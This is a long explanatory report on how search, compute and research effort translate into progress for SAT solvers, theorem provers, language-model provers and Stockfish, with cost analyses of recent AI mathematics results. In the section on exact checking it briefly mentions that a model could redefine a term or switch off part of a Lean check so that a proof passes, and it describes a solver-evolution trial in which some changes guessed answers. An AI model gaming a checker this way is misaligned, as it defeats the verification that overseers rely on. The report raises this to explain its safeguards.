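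The factor of 50 comes from the 105 problems, out of 339, that both generations of solvers could finish within a day, so it leaves out the largest improvement, which was on problems only the new solvers could finish. In a standard 2017 collection of 240 problems, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day even on a modern computer, while the new ones solved those in 104 seconds on average. The speed-up on these problems can't be calculated because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

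Including unsolved problems with an assumed time can produce almost any average speed-up. If every failure counts as the time limit, the average speed-up on that collection is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If a failure counts as a hundred times the 24-hour limit, it is 8,125. Koch and colleagues therefore report the speed-up on shared problems and the number of newly solvable problems separately. They add that developers have tuned recent solvers on these public collections, which may exaggerate progress.

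Earlier estimates depend on which problems are selected in the same way. Robert Bixby, who studied the commercial solver CPLEX, concluded that between 1987 and 2001 linear programming became a thousand times faster because of better machines and another thousand times faster because of better algorithms. A model that would once have taken a year to solve then took less than 30 seconds. Bixby and colleagues found that, on average, the 2002 version of CPLEX solved integer programs 12 times faster than the 1997 version, but 528 times faster when the problems had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

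That second figure probably exaggerates the gain. Just reordering the constraints of an integer program can greatly change the solution time, so some problems were slow for the old version only by bad luck. A new version would be faster on those even if it were no better on average.

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes the largest estimate, that algorithms alone made integer programming 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. That would be 76% a year, far more than the 22% that Koch and colleagues found for a later but overlapping period. There is reason to be careful with such long-run figures. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) relied for its own comparison on an analysis by the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells a solver, and points out that he had an incentive to show large gains. However, a cap on running time made the older solvers in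 that analysis look better than they were.

### What a thousandfold speed-up adds

How much a speed-up helps depends on how the cost of a problem grows with its size. If the cost grows as the cube of the size, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle problems ten times as large. But suppose a problem with n variables takes 2^(cn) steps. In a budget of T steps, the solver can then handle

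n = log₂ T / c

variables, and multiplying T by 1,000 adds log₂(1000)/c, or about 10/c. If c is 1, that is 10 more variables. If c is 0.05, it is 200.

This relation also holds between search depth and nodes in chess, with c corresponding to the logarithm of the branching factor. Faster hardware increases T, while a better algorithm can reduce c. Halving c doubles the size of the largest solvable problem, which no constant speed-up can do for large problems.

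SAT solvers handle practical formulas with millions of variables and clauses, so the time needed to solve these formulas doesn't grow like 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. The formulas come from circuits, programs and schedules, and their structure allows short chains of inference to rule out most assignments. Other families of formulas can't be solved efficiently with the inferences that conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) can make.

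The pigeonhole formulas are the classic example. They encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. With 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables, one for each pair of pigeon and hole. It has 11 clauses requiring every pigeon to have a hole and 550 requiring that no two pigeons share one. Counting shows that this is impossible, but a basic CDCL solver learns clauses only through resolution, which combines two clauses into a third and has no direct way to count. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof for these formulas is exponentially long in n. If the work doubles with each extra hole, a solver that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more holes in the same time.

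A lower bound like Haken's applies to a method of reasoning, not to the problem itself. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) gives another example, formulas built from "exclusive or" constraints. CDCL can need exponentially long proofs for them, while Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for systems of linear equations, solves them in polynomial time.

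Random formulas are hard in a different way, because they have no evident structure to exploit. In the usual version, each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. With few clauses per variable, a formula has many solutions and a solver soon finds one. With many clauses, most guesses quickly lead to a contradiction. In between, near 4.26 clauses per variable, formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) reports that the median number of branches a CDCL solver explores peaks sharply near this threshold. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random unsatisfiable formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs.

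Measurements on mixed collections of problems also show small returns to extra time. In the study of integer programs, the old solvers solved only 14 more problems when given 24 hours instead of two. Koch and colleagues expect more and faster processor cores to make little difference to which problems can be solved, and say that new algorithms are needed to solve large numbers of hard ones.

Results from the 2026 SAT Competition agree with this. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, the group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives the winning totals for three tracks.

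| Processor cores | Time limit | Core-seconds per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

Mallob produced both of the last two results, and it solved one more formula with five times the computing. The effective increase was less than fivefold, because parallel solvers repeat some work, as parallel chess engines do. But the runner-up on 32 cores solved only 282 formulas, 18 fewer than Mallob with the same computing. The 800 cores were still useful, because they solved as many formulas in a fifth of the time.

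### Proofs by a million cases

Mathematicians have used SAT solvers to settle questions with far too many cases to check one by one. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the natural numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they can't. Such a division is possible only for the numbers up to 7,824. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to divide the numbers up to 7,825, a count with more than 2,300 digits.

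In their method, cube-and-conquer, a look-ahead solver first splits the formula into separate cases called cubes, testing the effect of each possible guess before making one. A CDCL solver then works on each cube, and many computers can do this in parallel. The search covered a million cubes and took about two days on 800 processor cores.

The resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes, which Heule and colleagues compressed to a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent check with a formally verified program, which took several times as much processor time as finding the result. Solving the cubes again took 508 days of processor time, converting the proof took 871, and checking it took 2,608.

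Schur number five required an even larger proof. It is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into five parts so that no part contains a, b and c with a + b = c. *Schur Number Five* (2017) showed that it is 160, a century after Issai Schur introduced these numbers. There are about 10¹¹² ways to divide the numbers from 1 to 161 into five parts, which cube-and-conquer reduced to millions of cases. The proof was more than two petabytes, ten times the size of the one for Pythagorean triples. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) puts the time needed to verify it at about 36 processor-years.

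*Schur Number Five* warns that the next Schur number might be beyond any computational method. It also discusses a variant, the fifth weak Schur number, which mathematicians have conjectured since the 1950s to be 196. That is not much larger than 160, the fifth Schur number, but the formula would probably be much harder to solve because it lacks some of the short clauses that help a solver make deductions. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, even among closely related problems.

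### Solvers rewritten by language models

Since 2025, several groups have had language models do the algorithmic work. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system built at NVIDIA. It started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another wrote the code. The system then checked that the new solver gave correct answers and valid proofs, and ran it on 400 formulas, which took about an hour on 800 computers.

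The scores improved quickly during the first five to ten cycles and more slowly after that. The solver overtook the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 formulas after about 50 cycles, and the run ended after 70. On the 2025 formulas, which the system had not used, its best solver finished 347 of 400, compared with 334 for that year's winner and 331 for the runner-up.

These are Yu and colleagues' own measurements. The official report, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), lists 327 solved formulas for the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, and 321 for the runner-up, and has no SATLUTION entry. Its totals differ from Yu and colleagues' because of hardware. Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners "human-designed", but according to Green and colleagues, the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB had also used language models to improve an existing solver.

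The 13 extra formulas gained over 70 cycles matter because the competition ranks solvers by their average time and counts each unsolved formula as twice the 5,000-second limit. The official winner's average was 2,265 seconds, of which 1,825 came from the 73 formulas it failed to solve. Doubling its speed on all the others would have lowered its average by only about 220 seconds. Solving about 9 more formulas quickly, or about 18 more just before the time limit, would have lowered it by the same amount.

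The checks were essential. In an early trial of 20 cycles without fixed rules for the models, 7 cycles failed and 8 made the solver much worse. Some changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable. Such wrong guesses are easy to catch because every answer in SAT solving has to come with evidence.

Green and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a separate solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas. The model could see 80% of the formulas in each family, and the rest served as a test. A solver cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to produce. On average, the new solvers were 12 times as fast as the best of four past competition winners on each family, or 5 times as fast when the time for checking the answers is included. They matched or beat the best past winner on 64% of the families, and with checking they were at least 100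 times as fast on 14%.

A general solver built from more than a hundred early versions won what Green and colleagues call the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. They probably mean the ranking for satisfiable formulas, because SAtRes lists a different winner for the main track.

There is less evidence for integer programming. *Agentic MIP Research* (2026) notes that the latest major version of SCIP, an open-source solver, solved only two more problems from the 2017 collection than the previous version. It proposes having language models write and test additions to the solver. *LLM4Branch* (2026) reports that a language model found rules for choosing where to branch that outperformed other methods running on ordinary processors. It found the rules on small problems, and they also worked on larger ones.

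Specialised SAT solvers can make their largest gains by abandoning the usual search. In one of the 189 families, the problem is whether a chessboard can hold more rooks than it has rows without any two attacking each other. The specialised solver detects this structure in the clauses and proves by counting that the rooks don't fit, which is the pigeonhole argument. On a large enough board, a solver without this argument couldn't catch up even on a computer a thousand times faster. Random formulas near the threshold have no known structure of this kind, so a specialised solver that still relies on resolution would face the same exponential growth on them as any other solver.

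## What more search buys in automated theorem proving

A SAT solver has a finite number of assignments to rule out. But most theorems concern infinitely many objects, such as all whole numbers or all graphs, and a program that looks for a proof can search forever without finding out whether one exists. Two of the strongest classical provers are E, written by Stephan Schulz, and Vampire, from a group around Andrei Voronkov. Newer systems use language models to propose proofs.

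### Classical provers and their time limits

E and Vampire assume that the statement to be proved is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. Suppose the axioms are that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is, and the goal is to prove that 4 is even. The prover assumes that 4 is not even, then derives that 2 is even and that 4 is even, which contradicts the assumption. But the axioms also imply that 6, 8 and 10 are even, which doesn't help the proof, and most of what a prover derives in a real problem is just as useless.

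The method is called saturation, because with unlimited time the prover would derive every consequence it needs to consider. It works in a loop:

1. The prover keeps one set of statements that it has already combined with each other and another set that is waiting.
2. It picks a waiting statement, usually a short one and now and then the oldest.
3. It combines this statement with every statement in the first set and adds the results to the waiting set.
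4. It deletes statements that simpler ones make redundant.
5. It stops when it finds a contradiction, when nothing is waiting, or when time runs out.

After n rounds the prover has tried about n²/2 pairs, so ten times as much time allows only about three times as many rounds. The number of possible statements also grows exponentially with their length. So if a prover works through the short ones first, each tenfold increase in time extends the length it can reach by a roughly constant amount, much as it extends a chess engine's search depth.

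In competition results, an automated theorem prover solves most of the problems within its reach early. Geoff Sutcliffe, who runs the annual contest for these provers, and Christian Suttner studied how solutions accumulate over time in *Evaluating General Purpose Automated Theorem Proving Systems* (2001). They named the point beyond which a linear increase in time brings few further solutions the Peter Principle Point, after the rule that people rise to the level of their incompetence.

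Trying different provers or settings helps more than running one prover for longer. *Sledgehammer: Judgement Day* (Böhme and Nipkow, 2010) tested E, Vampire and a third prover on 1,240 goals. Running all three in parallel for five seconds solved about as many goals as running a single prover for two minutes, which uses eight times as much total computing time. Vampire's developers use the same effect within one program by dividing its time into many short runs with different settings.

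### Language models that write proofs

Most of the newer systems write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a finished proof. A typical system works as follows:

1. A person or another program writes the statement in Lean and leaves the proof blank.
2. The model proposes a single step or a complete proof.
3. Lean checks the proposal. After a valid step it returns what remains to be proved, and after a faulty one it returns an error message.
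4. A step-by-step prover extends its search tree from a promising position. A whole-proof prover tries again, sometimes with the error message as a guide.
5. During training, developers use the verdicts to adjust the model, so that proofs like the successful ones become more likely.

This resembles the AlphaZero loop, with Lean in place of the rules of the game. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a tree search derived from AlphaZero's. In 2024 it solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes the system. On past Olympiad problems, searching for 12 hours instead of two minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, a 360-fold increase, raised the solve rate by about ten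 percentage points. For the hardest problems, the system also generates variants of each one and trains on them. With hundreds of TPU-days per problem, this added roughly another 15 points.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, both from 2025, write whole proofs, so their search budget is the number of proofs they attempt for each problem. The table shows their developers' results on miniF2F, a set of 244 mostly competition problems.

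| System | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion parameters) | 1 | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion) | 32 | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion) | 1,024 | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion) | 8,192 | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8 billion) | 32 | 84.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) | 32 | 88.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion), correcting its errors | 32 | 90.4% |

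DeepSeek's model gained 20 points from the first 32-fold increase in attempts and 4 from the next. On PutnamBench, a harder set of about 660 university competition problems, the larger Goedel model solved 86 with 184 attempts per problem. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which proves useful lemmas first and builds on them, solved 331 in July 2025. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% of the set that December. The systems had very different budgets, so the differences in their results reflect both better methods and more search.

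### The chance that one of k attempts succeeds

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a single problem, the chance that at least one attempt finds a proof rises quickly with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, that chance is 39% after a hundred attempts and 99.3% after a thousand.

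In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, Lean proofs and programming. Across a collection of problems, the share solved often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On one set of software repairs, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slow curve to differences in problem difficulty. Suppose a prover is given 100 problems in five groups of 20, and its chance of solving a problem on one attempt is 50% in the first group, 5% in the second, then 0.5%, 0.05% and 0.005%. The prover stops working on a problem once it solves it.

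| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems solved, on average | Extra attempts per extra solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | |
| 10 | 29 | 39 |
| 100 | 49 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 8,500 |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 20,000 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts makes another group of problems likely to be solved, so the total rises by nearly 20 each time until no groups remain. If all 100 problems had p = 0.5%, the total would instead jump from 5 at 10 attempts to 99 at 1,000.

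For a continuous spread, let the density of problems near p = 0 be proportional to p^(a−1). Since (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for small p, the share still unsolved is proportional to

∫ e^(−kp) · p^(a−1) dp ∝ k^(−a).

The chance that a given problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the number of unsolved problems across the whole set falls as a power law with exponent a. With a = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the number of unsolved problems. The hardest problems determine a, so a benchmark with many nearly impossible problems gives a flat curve even if the prover is good at the rest. Problems that the prover has no chance of solving on any attempt (p = 0) remain unsolved however many attempts it makes.

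Two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a set of 48 research-level problems with known answers, show this spread on a small scale. The model solved 6 problems in each run and 8 in the two combined, so it solved four of them twice. If all 48 had been equally hard, the runs would have had fewer than one solved problem in common on average, and the combined total would have been about 11.

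### What a logarithmic axis conceals

In *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord objects to the usual practice of plotting such results on a logarithmic compute axis. He argues that charts of this kind for OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, on which performance rises steadily, look like healthy progress but show the poor scaling typical of brute force.

The worked example has the same problem. On a logarithmic axis, its first five points lie almost on a straight line, even though the number of attempts needed for another solution rises more than two-hundredfold. On an ordinary axis 20 centimetres wide and ending at 10,000 attempts, the first 49 solutions would fall within the first two millimetres.

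Ord adds that a logarithmic axis makes it easy to mistake the effect of more compute for a better model. If a newer model's scores merely continue the old line further to the right, the gain comes from using more compute. Showing that the model itself is better requires comparing scores at equal compute, and Ord found little evidence in the charts that o3 improved on o1 by that measure.

His point is about how much search is needed, and a large amount can still be worthwhile. The problems solved last are the hardest, and one of them may be worth more than all the easy ones, so a flat curve on a linear axis can also be misleading.

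### More attempts or a better model

Through better training, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved nearly as much of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had a few months earlier with 8,192, or 256 times as many. Going from 32 to 8,192 attempts had cut DeepSeek-Prover-V2's unsolved share from 17.6% to 11.1%. At that rate, halving the share would take about 4,000 times as many attempts. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a language model's error rate by scaling up training with an unchanged method takes roughly 90 times the compute.

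Epoch AI found a similar jump on Tier 4. Before it tested GPT-5.2 Pro, all models together had solved 13 of the 48 problems over all their recorded runs. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a single run of the new model solved 15, including four that no model had solved before, but missed two of the earlier 13.

Repeated sampling multiplies a model's existing chance of finding a proof, whereas a better model can raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds from one in a million to one in ten. This comparison somewhat overstates the better model's advantage, because the cost of the attempts excludes what its developers spent on training it.

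### 68 open problems at a fixed price

Announcements of solved problems rarely include the number of failed attempts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's figure of roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find ten solutions published in August 2026. That is about $200 each, but we can't infer the cost of a new solution from it, because the model may have failed on any number of other problems.

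*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on a list of problems fixed in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open. A model has one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without internet access or human help, and each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

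Adamczewski and Bloom divide the $300 by the success rate and get about $10,000 per solution, fifty times the price in the August announcement. The successful attempts cost only $218 and $247, so nearly all the money went on failed ones.

They also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. Across everything they tried, it solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
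|---|---|---|
| 74, on colouring nearly two-colourable graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees contained in graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five. These two points do not belong on one curve, because budgets, agent settings and the number of attempts per problem all varied. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also states that the extra attempts are not a benchmark score.

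A pricing error complicates the comparison further. The software counted GPT-6 Astra's usage at about half its actual price, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 spent $545 to $572. Problem 1 was solved during this main run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded it. With a limit of about $550, the score would have been 3 of 68. The $20,000 evidently counts only the first $300 of each attempt, since the 65 failures cost at least $35,000 at actual prices. The later attempts therefore added two new problems, 548 and 571, for roughly $180,000.

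Much of that money went on problems that were never solved. Fifty-six problems remained unsolved after 172 completed attempts, or about three each. Three failures are weak evidence about any one problem, because they would happen 5% of the time even if each attempt had a 63% chance of success. If all 56 were equally hard, 172 failures would make a chance of success above about 2% per attempt unlikely. More plausibly, the problems vary in difficulty, and we can't tell from these data whether ten more attempts at each would solve several or none.

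Solving the same problem more than once sometimes produced a different argument. On a first, superficial reading, the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also use three.

Two months later, on 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The page attributes many of them to a single release by OpenAI. An unreleased model thus got further than three rounds of attempts with GPT-6 Astra, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute the model used on the problems it failed to solve.

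### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release on 6 October 2026, with 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. If those claims are right, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

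Most results came from one fixed procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The exceptions include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each published result cost $1,100 to $11,000. That range includes the Erdős benchmark's $10,000 figure, but the problems, the standard of proof and the prices all differ.

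Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases to repair the proof. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

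At the end of November, much of the rest still needed checking. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the new case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but he doubted that anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

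OpenAI has since made larger claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that on 26 October it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the worst-case time for SAT grows at least like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. If the disproof is correct, better algorithms can bring c as close to zero as anyone likes, though they may be useless in practice. OpenAI released this proof for experts to study but is withholding a 1,147-page proof on the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics.

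### Why exact checking suits search

More attempts help only if the system can recognise a correct one. With an exact checker, the chance of solving a problem is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Without one, the system also has to choose among its attempts. Brown and colleagues measured the difference on school mathematics problems with a small language model. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from about 83% to 98%, but the share that the system got right by choosing among its own answers stayed near 41%.

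Even rare mistakes by the reviewer matter on hard problems. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is a correct proof, and the reviewer accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. The reviewer accepts about ten wrong proofs for each correct one, so only about 9% of the accepted proofs are right. More attempts don't change that percentage, because they add correct and wrong proofs in the same proportion.

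Human referees make fewer such mistakes, but they are slow. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which thirty experts reviewed 39 machine-written proofs, with two or three referees for each. Reviewing a new system's proofs would take the same effort again. Lean can check any number of attempts, and each proof it accepts can also safely be used for training.

A search this thorough will also find gaps in the checker. Without further safeguards, a model could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or switch off part of the check. The Erdős benchmark therefore runs each submission through a separate program, Comparator, which confirms that the proof is of exactly the original statement, uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passes when Lean's kernel checks it from scratch.

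Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release's Lean proofs. In a related problem, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids, does not match the written paper. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, so the code and the paper may give different proofs.

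Translating a proof into Lean can also cost more than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled a question of Erdős about points at equal distances, the written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model with a $300 cap may therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before translating it into Lean.

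## How much research effort each gain in engine strength has cost

A better prover or chess engine can get the same results with much less search, but finding the improvement also takes people and computers. The Stockfish project has an unusually complete record of this work because its developers test changes by running games and publish the results.

### How Stockfish accepts a change

Anyone can propose a change. The contributor guide *Creating my first test* tells people to copy the current source code, edit it and submit the result to Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. Fishtest plays the edited version against the current one, first in games of 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move, then in games six times as long.

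A sequential test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change gains 0 points or 2, and stops when the results favor one strongly enough. It keeps a running total, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the results fit the second hypothesis than the first. The change passes if the total reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. Because e^2.94 is about 19, the chance of a wrong decision is about 5% if either hypothesis is exactly right.

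Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's bounds as 0 and 2 points in the short games and 0.5 and 2.5 in the long ones. A change that only removes code has easier bounds, −1.75 and 0.25, so developers can delete code that adds almost nothing. The total is approximately

n · (b − a) · (x − (a + b)/2) / 347²,

where n is the number of games, a and b are the bounds, and x is the measured gain in normalized Elo, with the standard deviation calculated from pairs of games.

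Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025) records a typical successful change, which slightly adjusted how far the search shortens some lines. In 141,120 short games, the new version won 36,860 and lost 36,390, a gain of 1.2 ordinary or 2.25 normalized Elo points. The formula gives a total of 2.93, the same as Fishtest reported. In 66,576 long games, the change then gained 2.0 ordinary Elo points.

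The bounds also determine how often changes of a given size pass. The table assumes that a change gains the same amount in short and long games.

| True gain, normalized Elo | Passes short test | Passes long test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99% | 98% |

Testing rejects almost all useless changes, but it also rejects most changes worth one point. Lowering the bounds would catch more of these small gains but require many more games. A short test of a change worth exactly 0 or 2 points takes about 160,000 games on average, and looking for gains half as large would take four times as many. For engines outside the top 200, Chess Programming Wiki suggests bounds of 0 and 10, which on the same scale would need about 6,400 games. The best engine therefore needs about 25 times as many games per test as a weak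 one, before counting the changes that fail.

### What each release gained

According to its release notes, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over version 15. Later major versions have gained nearly as much over their predecessors.

| Version | Release | Largest gain in Elo | Game pairs won for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | June 2023 | 50 | up to 12 |
| 17 | September 2024 | 46 | up to 4.5 |
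| 18 | January 2026 | 46 | 4 |
| 19 | September 2026 | 44 | over 3 |

If gains simply added up, 46 points would take 23 to 40 changes like the one from December 2025. Testing only the successful changes would take roughly 5 to 8 million games. But some changes are worth far more than others. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018) records the developers' estimates for individual search methods. Singular extensions, which search deeper when one move stands out from the rest, were worth 60 points, while razoring, which cuts short the search of positions that look hopeless, was worth 2.

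The largest recent break in the trend came in August 2020, when the neural network was added. The developers were then running regression tests of 40,000 games each, and according to Chess Programming Wiki the line of progress rose sharply after the change. Computer Chess Index (2026) gives each version three ratings, and the table shows the smallest and largest of the resulting gains.

| Versions | Period | Gain in Elo | Gain per year |
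|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | November 2016 to January 2020 | 104–131 | 32–41 |
| 11 to 12 | January to September 2020 | 90–168 | 144–269 |
| 12 to 15 | September 2020 to April 2022 | 69–135 | 43–83 |
| 15 to 18 | April 2022 to January 2026 | 22–92 | 6–24 |

In the last row, from version 17 to 18, the index shows gains of 10 to 31 points, while Stockfish's release notes list gains of up to 46. The index uses a conventional opening book, so draws hide more of the improvement. The slowdown is therefore partly real and partly a result of how the index measures strength.

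### Old engines on new computers

Faster computers also raised ratings in these decades. In 2021 Paul Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the effects of hardware and software. He suspected a third factor was involved, because programmers design new engines for bigger computers.

He proposed two matches. The first would slow the new engine until it played only as well as an old engine on its original hardware. The second would give the old engine more computing power until it played as well as the new engine on modern hardware. Suppose the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware's computing power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times that of the modern hardware. The software has then become 100 times more efficient at the old level of play, and the remaining factor of 100 in the second match appears only with large amounts of computing.

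Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimated how strong Stockfish 8, from 2016, would be on older computers. He had the engine play itself with half the time, then half again, and matched the resulting speeds to old processors. He estimated that it would have a rating of about 3,000 on a 1997 home computer and would match Kasparov on one from 1994. The slowed engine may have been stronger than he thought, because the estimate relies on a long chain of self-play matches, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

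In Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish 14 on a modern machine. This result shows only that the rating gap was probably at least 1,130 points, because a smaller gap should have produced a few draws.

Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, a good home processor became about 8 times as fast. An eightfold increase in computing power gained Stockfish 3 189 Elo points, which was 30% of the 631-point gap between the versions in Stockfish's own tests, or 50% of the 379-point gap on the CCRL list. Hippke therefore attributes 30 to 50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to software.

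The range comes from comparing one gain with gaps on two different scales. Measuring both contributions in doublings of computing power avoids this problem. Software contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and hardware a factor of 8, or three doublings, so software accounts for five eighths of the total. But the measurements are not very consistent. If three doublings closed only 189 points, the last two must have closed at least another 189, although each further doubling normally adds less. Hippke used games of 30 seconds or less, and some of the tests had only about 100 games.

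He expected the same split in longer games. Later evidence suggests that the software's share depends on the time control. According to Stockfish's notes for version 17, it analyses at least 6 times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality, which is consistent with the results of the project's ten-second games. In the project's one-minute games, version 14 would need about 16 times as much time to match version 17. The newer engine's advantage grows with the computing available, as Christiano suspected.

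### The returns to research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, relate such gains to the effort behind them, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ.

A is the efficiency of the software, so doubling A halves the computation needed for the same result. I is the research effort at a given time, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvement becomes as efficiency rises.

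The returns parameter is r = λ/β. If λ = 1, integrating the equation shows that A^β eventually grows in proportion to total effort so far, so each doubling of that total produces r = 1/β doublings of efficiency. For other values of λ, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort once both grow exponentially. If effort then grows by 10% a year and r is 0.8, efficiency grows by 8% a year.

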